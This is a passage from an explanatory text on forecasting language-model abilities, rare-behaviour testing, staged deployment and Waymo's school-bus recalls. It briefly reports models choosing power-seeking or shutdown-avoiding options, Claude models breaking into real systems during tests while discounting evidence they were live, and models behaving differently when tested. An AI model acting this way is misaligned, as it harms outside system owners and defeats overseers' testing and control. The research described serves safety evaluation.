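*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. If a task needs L correct steps and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p^L. The table shows this chance for ten steps.

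| Accuracy per step | Errors per 100 steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.90 |

Accuracy per step rises by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while the chance of completing the task rises more than eightfold. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each digit right a quarter of the time will get a five-digit answer right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten.

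Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing scoring, which gives credit only for fully correct answers, the ability to get longer answers right seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

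They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only when the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The jumps LaMDA showed on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

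The 92 percent would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those two scores anyway. The rescoring is better evidence because it changes the score but not the model's outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

### What this leaves unexplained

Someone who asks a software agent to repair a server needs all ten commands to work. If the agent gets nine right and deletes a database with the tenth, it has failed, and partial credit would hide the failure. In reply to the scoring argument, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the score that matters in many practical settings is all-or-nothing. A rise in that score from 11 to 90 percent is a real change in what the agent can do for its user.

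The scoring argument suggests that a developer could foresee that change by forecasting the accuracy per step and raising it to the tenth power. But this works only if errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true of real models. An agent that gets 90 percent of steps right on average would complete 35 percent of ten-step tasks if its errors were independent, 90 percent if they all fell in the same tenth of the tasks, and none if it made exactly one error in every task. A forecaster therefore needs results on whole tasks of several lengths as well as the average accuracy per step.

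A smoother score than accuracy doesn't always make performance predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced each step in calculating multiple-choice scores for five model families and twelve benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. After the researchers divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, only 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the correlation, and switching to accuracy weakened it further.

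A larger model's score on a multiple-choice test is hard to predict because it depends on how the probabilities of the wrong options change, as well as that of the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2 percent and the most likely wrong option 1 percent, with the rest going to words that aren't on the list. If a larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent, it gets the question wrong even though the probability of the correct option has doubled.

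Du and colleagues found jumps in performance that remained when they changed the score. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions throughout training. On eight sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For the exam questions, the probability that the models gave to the correct answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, which a model would get by giving all four options equal probability.

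Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, so loss predicted performance better than size did. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small models, where abilities appeared at nearly the same loss in almost every size. A developer who knows the threshold can use the scaling law to find the size needed to reach it. With the illustrative figures above, a loss of 2.2 requires about 3 billion weights. However, loss values are not comparable between models that are trained on different text or split it into tokens differently. Du and colleagues could locate the threshold only because their models had already crossed it.

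### Forecasting a jump from smaller models

Snell and colleagues tried to locate the threshold using only models that had not reached it. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and the more examples they train on, the earlier this happens. The researchers describe the score with two formulas:

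score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the model starts to improve, B is roughly the score from guessing, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The other letters are constants, and α is not the same as in the scaling law. The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and fitted all the constants together. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in a prompt to forecast E for models without fine-tuning.

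They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. They fitted the formulas to versions of the 3-billion-weight model saved during training, then checked the forecasts against the models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four benchmarks, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. To see how early the method works, they removed the most advanced of the small models from the fit. On MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, the forecasts still succeeded using only models trained with up to about a quarter of the compute of the first model to beat chance. On the other two benchmarks, the method needed models trained with up to about half that compute.

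An error of 0.1 in the loss can mean a large error in the predicted model size. In another experiment, the researchers forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start to solve a difficult set of programming problems at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-weight model. They convert this loss to a size of about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, a difference of 0.1 in the loss corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in size. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta did not train a larger LLaMA 2.

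*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes jumps in ability as inherently unpredictable. Snell and colleagues' results are evidence against that, but their method can predict a jump only once models reach about a quarter of the compute at which it occurs. For comparison, PaLM used about five times the compute of the largest model that had failed the Word in Context benchmark. Snell and colleagues contrast their range with that of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which were made from models with as little as a thousandth of its compute but covered tasks on which smaller models had already begun to improve.

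### Differences between training runs

All these forecasts treat a model's abilities as a function of its size, data and loss. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) shows that the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, can matter too. The researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

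As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, even though the most common result jumped from failure to success. The exception was among the smallest models, where success abruptly became possible once the network had three layers. Most runs still failed until the models were considerably larger.

This matters because developers usually train one model at each size. Suppose the chance of success is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent at four successive sizes. A developer then has a 54 percent chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, at a size that depends on luck. In most other cases, the ability will appear at one size, disappear at a larger one and perhaps return.

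Zhao and colleagues then tried language models. Because training many from scratch would have cost too much, they reset the final layers of already trained Qwen2.5 models with 80 different seeds and trained them further. When a tenth of the new training data was MMLU questions, the models with half a billion weights split into two groups: some scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format, and others scored 25 percent or more. Nearly all the models with 1.5 billion weights scored in the higher range. The split in the smaller models also appeared in their loss on the MMLU answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it, but it did not appear in their loss on the training text.

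Resetting the final layers only approximates a new training run, and the largest commercial models may vary less from run to run. Still, a forecast for a task like this should give a probability of success. The variation is another reason to repeat the tests after retraining a model.

### How often the forecasts hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39 percent) had scores that followed a simple curve as the loss fell. Among the other 28, some scores jumped suddenly, some got worse with larger models, and some improved and then got worse. Others were too noisy to follow or showed no trend.

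The trend also depended on details of the experiment. In two studies that shared ten tasks, three of the tasks showed different patterns. Scores on a test of common-sense reasoning rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which used more answer options. On another test, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which of two training data sets looked better. Lourie and colleagues reused data from only two projects, so 39 percent is not a general success rate for forecasts. Still, a developer should check that a task scales predictably before relying on a curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that choosing scores carefully reduces but does not remove the irregularities.

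Newer methods drop the assumption of a simple curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. But an average can hide the cases that matter most for safety. If the method missed a 60-point jump on one task and was wrong by 1.1 points on each of the others, its average error would still be about 2 points.

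Other work forecasts scores for models that already exist. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests a program that takes between one and ten scores from a newly released model and predicts the rest from the records of earlier models. In a test on 27 models, a few scores from the new model improved the predictions more than extra records of old models did. Such a program can save testers work, but developers can't use it before training because it needs scores from the trained model.

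Training after pretraining adds more uncertainty. Developers train models further to follow instructions or solve problems, so models with similar pretraining compute can end up with very different abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper end of what developers have achieved with a given amount of compute, instead of a single expected score. This is probably more useful for preparing safeguards, since a company needs to be ready for the most capable version that someone could make from its model.

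### A current case: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and treats finding a flaw separately from exploiting it, which means working out an input that uses the flaw, for example to run an attacker's own commands.

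For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Some early comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several tests, which therefore couldn't be used to measure the gap between them.

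The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Twenty-one organisations recorded serious flaws at 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the organisations may have found more mainly because they searched more. To separate the effect of more searching from that of a more capable model, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and code.

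The closest thing to such a comparison comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is only one unusually well-checked program, and other users praised the model. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws is unclear, and that the model's main advantages there are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

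How predictable this was depends on which forecast is used. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model…*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend. Over a year, the first estimate implies a 2.8-fold increase and the second a nearly sixfold increase.

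These forecasts are by date, so they also depend on how large a model developers choose to train. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos Preview is roughly on trend given its size and the time since earlier models, and that the real break from the trend was the renewed ability to build larger models. If so, a scaling law could have been accurate while the forecast by date was wrong.

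### Rare behaviour and the number of uses

A software update triggers some of the faults that appear after release, but others were present during testing and the tests were too few to reveal them. If a model behaves in a certain way once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 1 percent chance of showing it (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01). In 100 million uses, the same unchanged model will behave that way about 100 times. If 10,000 tests show no failures, the zero-failure bound rules out only rates above 3 in 10,000. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 30,000 cases in 100 million uses.

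Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by estimating the probability that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. A request that the model refuses 99 times in 100 looks safe in a single test, but its elicitation probability of 1 percent shows that it is close to working.

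This also distinguishes two situations with the same overall rate of one in a million. Every request might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, or one request in a million might produce it every time. In the second situation, anyone who discovers such a request can produce the behaviour at will.

The method forecasts the highest elicitation probability in a large set of requests from those in a small one:

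- Testers measure the elicitation probability p of each request in the small set.
- They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
- They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
- They extend the line to the much smaller share that corresponds to the top request in the large set.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The line means that −log p for the top request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the top request in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and the top one in 1,000 has a 1 in 100 chance. The exponent has halved from 4 to 2. If it keeps halving, the top request will have a 1 in 10 chance among 10,000 requests and about a 1 in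 3 chance among 100,000 (10^(−0.5) = 0.32). A tester who saw only refusals in the first 1,000 could therefore predict that a set of 100,000 would include a request with about a 1 in 3 chance of succeeding.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this on the company's own models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one harmful sentence.

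The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. But the typical error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had a typical error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. This difference matters for safety because a forecast that is too low can lead a company to release a model it should have fixed.

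A smaller experiment more closely resembled real misuse. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one request would work more than half the time. Outside testers can use this version because it needs only the model's answers, but testing a thousand requests would take at least 100,000 answers. Even then, a request that works once in 10,000 attempts will usually show no successes in 100 answers.

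The researchers also forecast how often a business customer's instructions would lead a model answering multiple-choice questions to choose harmful options, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the small set had made the model favour the harmful option, which is where developers most need a forecast. The simpler method's error on these questions was 0.18, only modestly worse. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

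The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the straight line continues that far. The method also assumes that the tests and the real requests come from the same distribution. A company can approximate this by sampling requests from earlier users, but attackers who change their wording after each refusal will soon send requests unlike any in the sample.

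## Releasing a system into live operation

Searches, proofs and forecasts all leave some faults undiscovered, so developers usually release a system in stages. They run it first on recorded data, then on live data without letting it control anything, then under supervision, then unsupervised in a few places, and finally everywhere. Each stage is closer to real use and puts more people at risk if the system fails. Waymo releases its software gradually, but in autumn 2025 a new version made cars drive past stopped school buses.

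### Replay of recorded data

In a replay, engineers feed stored sensor recordings to the new version of the system and compare its outputs with those of the old one. If an archive holds 20,000 encounters with stopped school buses and the two versions' plans differ noticeably in 60 of them, people can watch those 60 in an afternoon instead of having to watch all 20,000. If the engineers run the replay on the same computer the car uses, they can also find frames the new version processes slowly.

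A replay stops being realistic once the new version would have acted differently, which is why Gao and colleagues' driving models looked much better on recorded turns than on turns they had to drive. The problem is smallest when the car is standing still. A recording of a car waiting for a bus stays valid for as long as the new version would also wait, so the replay can show whether it would drive off too early. Engineers will see this only if the archive contains such scenes and they check for it.

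### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system processes live inputs in real time, but nobody acts on its outputs. A hospital might connect a new alarm to its monitors for 30 weeks and log every alert without showing any to the nurses. This tests the alarm on current patients, including when sensors come loose or readings arrive late.

Shadow mode also gives the hospital a better test oracle than live use does, because an alert that nobody saw can't have prevented the collapse it predicted. The drawback is that staff might have saved some patients if they had seen the alerts.

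Suppose 60 patients collapse during the trial. The alarm would have caught 57 of them, and would also have sounded 1,140 times for patients who did not collapse. The hospital learns that the alarm catches about 95 percent of collapses, with 20 false alerts for each true one. It doesn't learn how nurses will respond when nearly all alerts are false. If they respond in time to 70 percent of the true ones, the alarm will help with only about 40 of the 60 collapses. Shadow mode can't measure that response rate, because it never shows how the world reacts to the system's actions.

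Shadow mode can't show how other drivers would react to new driving software. If the software would have pulled into a gap that the human driver left alone, the log can't show whether the car behind would have braked. Shadow mode is even less informative for an agent that repairs servers. In a ten-command repair, only the first command gets a realistic test, because nobody runs it and the agent has no output from which to choose the second.

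### Supervised use

Under supervision, the system acts but a person can stop it. For example, a trained driver sits behind the wheel, or an engineer approves each command. Developers can now see how other people respond to its actions and whether small errors build up into large ones.

However, the supervisor's interventions hide some outcomes. If a test driver brakes as the car approaches a stopped bus, nobody knows whether the car would have braked by itself a second later. Developers can continue the scene in a simulator from the moment of the takeover, but then the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. Suppose drivers take over 100 times and the simulator correctly predicts a violation in 5 of those cases. If it misses a violation in 5 of the other 95, the true number is 10, twice the prediction.

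Supervision also takes a lot of staff time. A hundred cars that each drive 150 supervised miles a day need 67 days to cover a million miles. A car with a trained driver on board needs less help from remote staff, so these miles are weak evidence of how well the remote staff will do their job.

### Limited and wider release

In a limited release, the developer removes the supervisor but restricts the places, hours, users or number of copies. A taxi company might install the new version on a tenth of its cars. The other cars, driving the same streets in the same weeks, serve as a comparison group, which avoids most disputes about human benchmarks. The company can also see for the first time how the software, passengers and remote staff work together without a driver on board.

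A limited release is likely to miss faults that are rare relative to the distance driven, and it can't reveal faults that depend on conditions the system never encounters. For example, a driving system tried out only in July will encounter very few school buses, so the trial may miss faults in how it responds to them.

A wider release eventually exposes rare faults, but by then every car has them. A human driver who misunderstands the law on school buses endangers people on one route, but a fault in shared software can endanger people in several cities in the same week. Developers therefore widen a release in steps and keep the previous version ready to restore.

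### How a new prediction method triggered an old rule

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side. On undivided roads, this generally applies to traffic in both directions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains why its cars sometimes stopped and then drove on.

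Waymo's software had long contained features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. In some encounters with school buses, this led to the following sequence:

- The car stopped, or began to stop, for the bus.
- Using the new predictions, the software calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
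- The older features then made the car move off to clear the way, while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The older features had not caused this behaviour before the August release. They are sensible when a city bus is trying to pull out, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average. Testing each part separately could therefore have missed the fault, which came from how the parts interacted. In principle, a replay could have caught it, because the car was often standing still. The test oracle could have been a simple rule that the car must not move while the stop arm is out. The filing does not describe the tests that Waymo ran on the August release.

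The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring, and it did not lead to a citation. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, and it reported no collisions.

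NHTSA learned of the problem from the news. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. This account differs from Waymo's description of its first known event, so the two events may be separate. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It considered earlier incidents likely, given how many miles the cars had driven.

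### Whether a trial would have revealed it

According to NHTSA, Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week, or roughly 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known event and the day Waymo finished installing its fix. Twelve citations over that distance is about one per 1.3 million miles.

If Waymo had first tried the release on a few cars for a million miles, the expected number of citations would have been 12/16, or 0.75. The chance of seeing none, and so getting no warning, would have been e^(−0.75), or 47 percent. A 95 percent chance of at least one citation would have required about 4 million miles, which the whole fleet drove in two weeks.

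Citations undercount events, because a police officer or camera has to record the car and someone has to issue the ticket. The table shows the citation rate alongside a rate four times as high, which would be the true rate of events if only one in four led to a citation.

| Length of trial | Chance of no citation | Chance of no event, if events are four times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 miles | 83% | 47% |
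| 1 million miles | 47% | 5% |
| 2 million miles | 22% | 0.2% |
| 4 million miles | 5% | Less than 0.001% |

The true ratio is unknown, but the table shows that the chance of missing the problem depends heavily on what the company looks for. In a million-mile trial, staff who waited for citations would still have had a 47 percent chance of finding nothing. If they had searched the cars' own recordings for every stopped school bus, that chance would have been 5 percent.

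Miles are also a poor unit for measuring this fault, since most miles include no school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asks Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. If this happens once every 2,000 miles, the 16 million miles would include 8,000 encounters, and the cars would have received a citation in one of every 667. If staged encounters produced the fault at the same rate, 2,000 of them would give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Staging one every five minutes would take 167 hours in total.

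A staged test has to reproduce the cause of the behaviour being tested. Waymo's cars moved off because the software calculated that they were in another vehicle's way. A parked bus on an empty test track might never trigger that calculation, however many times the testers repeated the scene.

### The fix and the recall

In October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in the number of cars passing school buses and identified the fault. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to install a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The corrected software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo tested the correction and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

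Driving on public roads could have contributed little to that test. The fleet drove about 1.7 million miles in the six days before installation began. Even if every car had received the correction on the first of those days, there would have been about a 28 percent chance of no citations with a correction that did nothing. Waymo must have relied mainly on other evidence, such as simulation, replays or staged encounters.

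On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The filing, dated 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them, so none had to be taken to a garage.

The school district in Austin, Texas, did not think the fix had worked. By October, cameras on its buses had recorded 12 passes by Waymo cars, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. This count is different from the 12 citations in Waymo's filing, which run to mid-November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter that the district's lawyers sent to Waymo on 20 November, counts 19 passes since the start of the school year. In one case, a car drove past a bus while a student who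 had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Comparing the 19 violations with the 12 citations suggests that citations missed many events. However, some of the 19 may have had other causes, because the count starts in August, before most cars had the faulty release.

Five of the 19 incidents happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The letter cites them as proof that the updates were failing. They are weak evidence of that, because Waymo only began installing the correction on 5 November and took another 12 days to finish, so some or all of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have it. An incident on 1 December is better evidence, because every affected car had the correction by then. The district's police chief told Fox Business, in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally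 moving past school*, that a Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute while students got on.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Even if it applied only on weekdays, the pause would have covered about a quarter of the week. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it had agreed to the pause and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Axios reports that Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

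A pause would have reduced the risk without anyone having to understand the fault. Going back to the release before August would probably also have removed this behaviour, though it would have undone any other improvements in the August release. Waymo's account of its decisions does not mention that option.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

In December, Waymo tested its software with the district's school buses. The violations continued, bringing the total to 24 by mid-January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). One had a cause that correcting the driving software could not remove.

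The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order a recall. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, published in March 2026, describes an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane between them. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind.

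The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed in the lane beside it. The assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, passed the bus without a crash.

Five other drivers also passed the bus, which suggests that human drivers are a low standard. That may be why Waymo's board looked at their record. But the Waymo car had stopped correctly, and it passed the bus because of a remote assistant's answer. The violation is therefore relevant to Cummings's question about how much remote staff help Waymo's cars.

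Even a small error rate among remote staff could regularly cause such events. If cars sent staff queries about 5,000 stopped buses a year and staff wrongly answered "No" once in 500 times, cars would pass a stopped bus ten times a year. A second assistant could check each "No", but if both saw the same unclear image, they might make the same mistake. The company could also keep the car waiting whenever its own sensors detect flashing lights, whatever the assistant answers. It can accept many more unnecessary waits than unsafe departures, because a wrong "Yes" causes a short delay, while a wrong "No" sends a car past children.

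Developers can't find this kind of fault by testing only the driving software. Remote staff need to take part in the test, with the screens, delays and workload of normal service. On 3 December, more than a month before this event, NHTSA asked Waymo to explain when the software or a remote assistant may let a car proceed despite a stopped school bus.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. The agency will also assess what caused these later incidents.

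The word "most" does not show whether the correction worked, because the two periods differ in length. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before Waymo finished installing the correction, and 30 afterwards. If NHTSA's count ran until the query opened, the later period lasted 50 weeks, in which the cars would have driven 175 million miles at 3.5 million a week. The incident rate would then have fallen by 86 percent. If the count stopped in mid-January, after perhaps 20 million miles, the rate would have risen by 20 percent. The public can't tell which case is closer to the truth, partly because the agency has kept the total confidential.

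Waymo told reporters that it had improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the…* (2026). If this account is complete, it is strong evidence of improvement. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 80 million miles and, at the autumn 2025 rate, received about 60 citations.

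Like any count of citations, the statement leaves out events such as the first one on 22 September. It also depends on how many districts have cameras on their buses and send tickets to Waymo. Records of every encounter with a stopped bus, before and after each software change, would be much better evidence.

### Floods and closed motorways

Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) places the event in San Antonio, Texas.

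The car detected the water but responded wrongly, so measuring how reliably it detects water would not have revealed the fault. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with two generations of the driving system, going back to March 2022. Unlike the school-bus fault, this one did not begin with a recent release. The cars may have had the fault for four years without encountering the combination of deep water and a fast road that exposed it.

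Waymo responded the same day by restricting when and where its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, records that the company was still developing a permanent remedy. Narrowing the operating domain is quick, but it works only if the company can predict where the danger will be. If a storm floods a road outside the restricted area, the cars there still have the original fault.

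The other recall involved motorways. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and entered planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, then recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

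The company says the software may sometimes have failed to recognise the construction zone, sometimes given too much importance to avoiding other hazards on the motorway, or both. The second possible cause resembles the school-bus fault, where the software gave too much importance to clearing the way. In both cases a reasonable aim took priority over a stricter duty. Testers could look for other such conflicts by listing the software's aims in pairs and building scenes in which the two aims conflict. With 20 aims there are 190 pairs, few enough to examine them all.

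The motorway events also show why the calculation for school buses can mislead. It assumes that events are independent, but 12 of these 13 happened on two days, as many cars with the same software met the same signs or cones. The fleet drove about 21 million miles on all roads between 11 April and 18 May. If the 13 events had been independent, a million-mile trial would have had a 54 percent chance of including no such event. Counting each day's events as one cluster leaves three, which raises that chance to 87 percent. A trial therefore needs to cover a variety of places and dates as well as enough distance.

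### New abilities or untested behaviour

Many deployed systems do not learn in use. Their weights stay the same until the developer installs an update, so going live can't give them new abilities. Live operation can supply inputs that the testers never tried, as the flood did, or connect the model to people and equipment that were missing from the tests, such as remote assistants. The school-bus behaviour was new in September 2025, but a software change introduced it, and the same release would have behaved the same way on a test track, given the same scene.

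*GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes an older case of a model with an ability that nobody wanted. The model, which listens and speaks in real time, was supposed to use only a few preset voices, but during testing it occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. In one recorded example, it exclaimed "No!" and carried on in a voice like the tester's. This probably happened because a model trained to continue audio learns to continue any voice it hears, including the user's, with the same skill that makes its preset voices sound natural.

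OpenAI trained the model to use only the preset voices and added a separate program that compares the outgoing voice with the chosen one and cuts off the reply if they differ. In the company's own tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation. The strength of that evidence depends on how many deviations were tested. By the 3/n rule, catching all of 300 deviations would rule out only miss rates above 1 percent. The underlying model could still imitate voices, so the behaviour would return if a developer used the model without the added program.

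A test can also become live operation by accident. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during four security tests. The models had been told the exercise was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Developers who test an agent's ability to cause damage therefore need to confirm that its connections are closed before the test begins, because instructions alone don't contain it.

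Staged release relies on a system behaving in later stages as it did in earlier ones. The models that Rost describes may not, because they behave differently when they detect a test. Systems that change during use also break this assumption. Some continue to train on new data, and some software agents keep notes that they read before later tasks. An agent with a month of notes may handle a request differently from the copy that passed the tests, even though its weights are identical. Its developers can save the notes with the software version and repeat the tests on both together.

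## Monitoring the system while it runs

Even after a carefully staged release, the system will meet situations that nobody tested. A runtime monitor can limit the harm by issuing a warning or handing control to a simpler system. To be useful, it has to act early enough to prevent harm, but not so readily that people switch it off.

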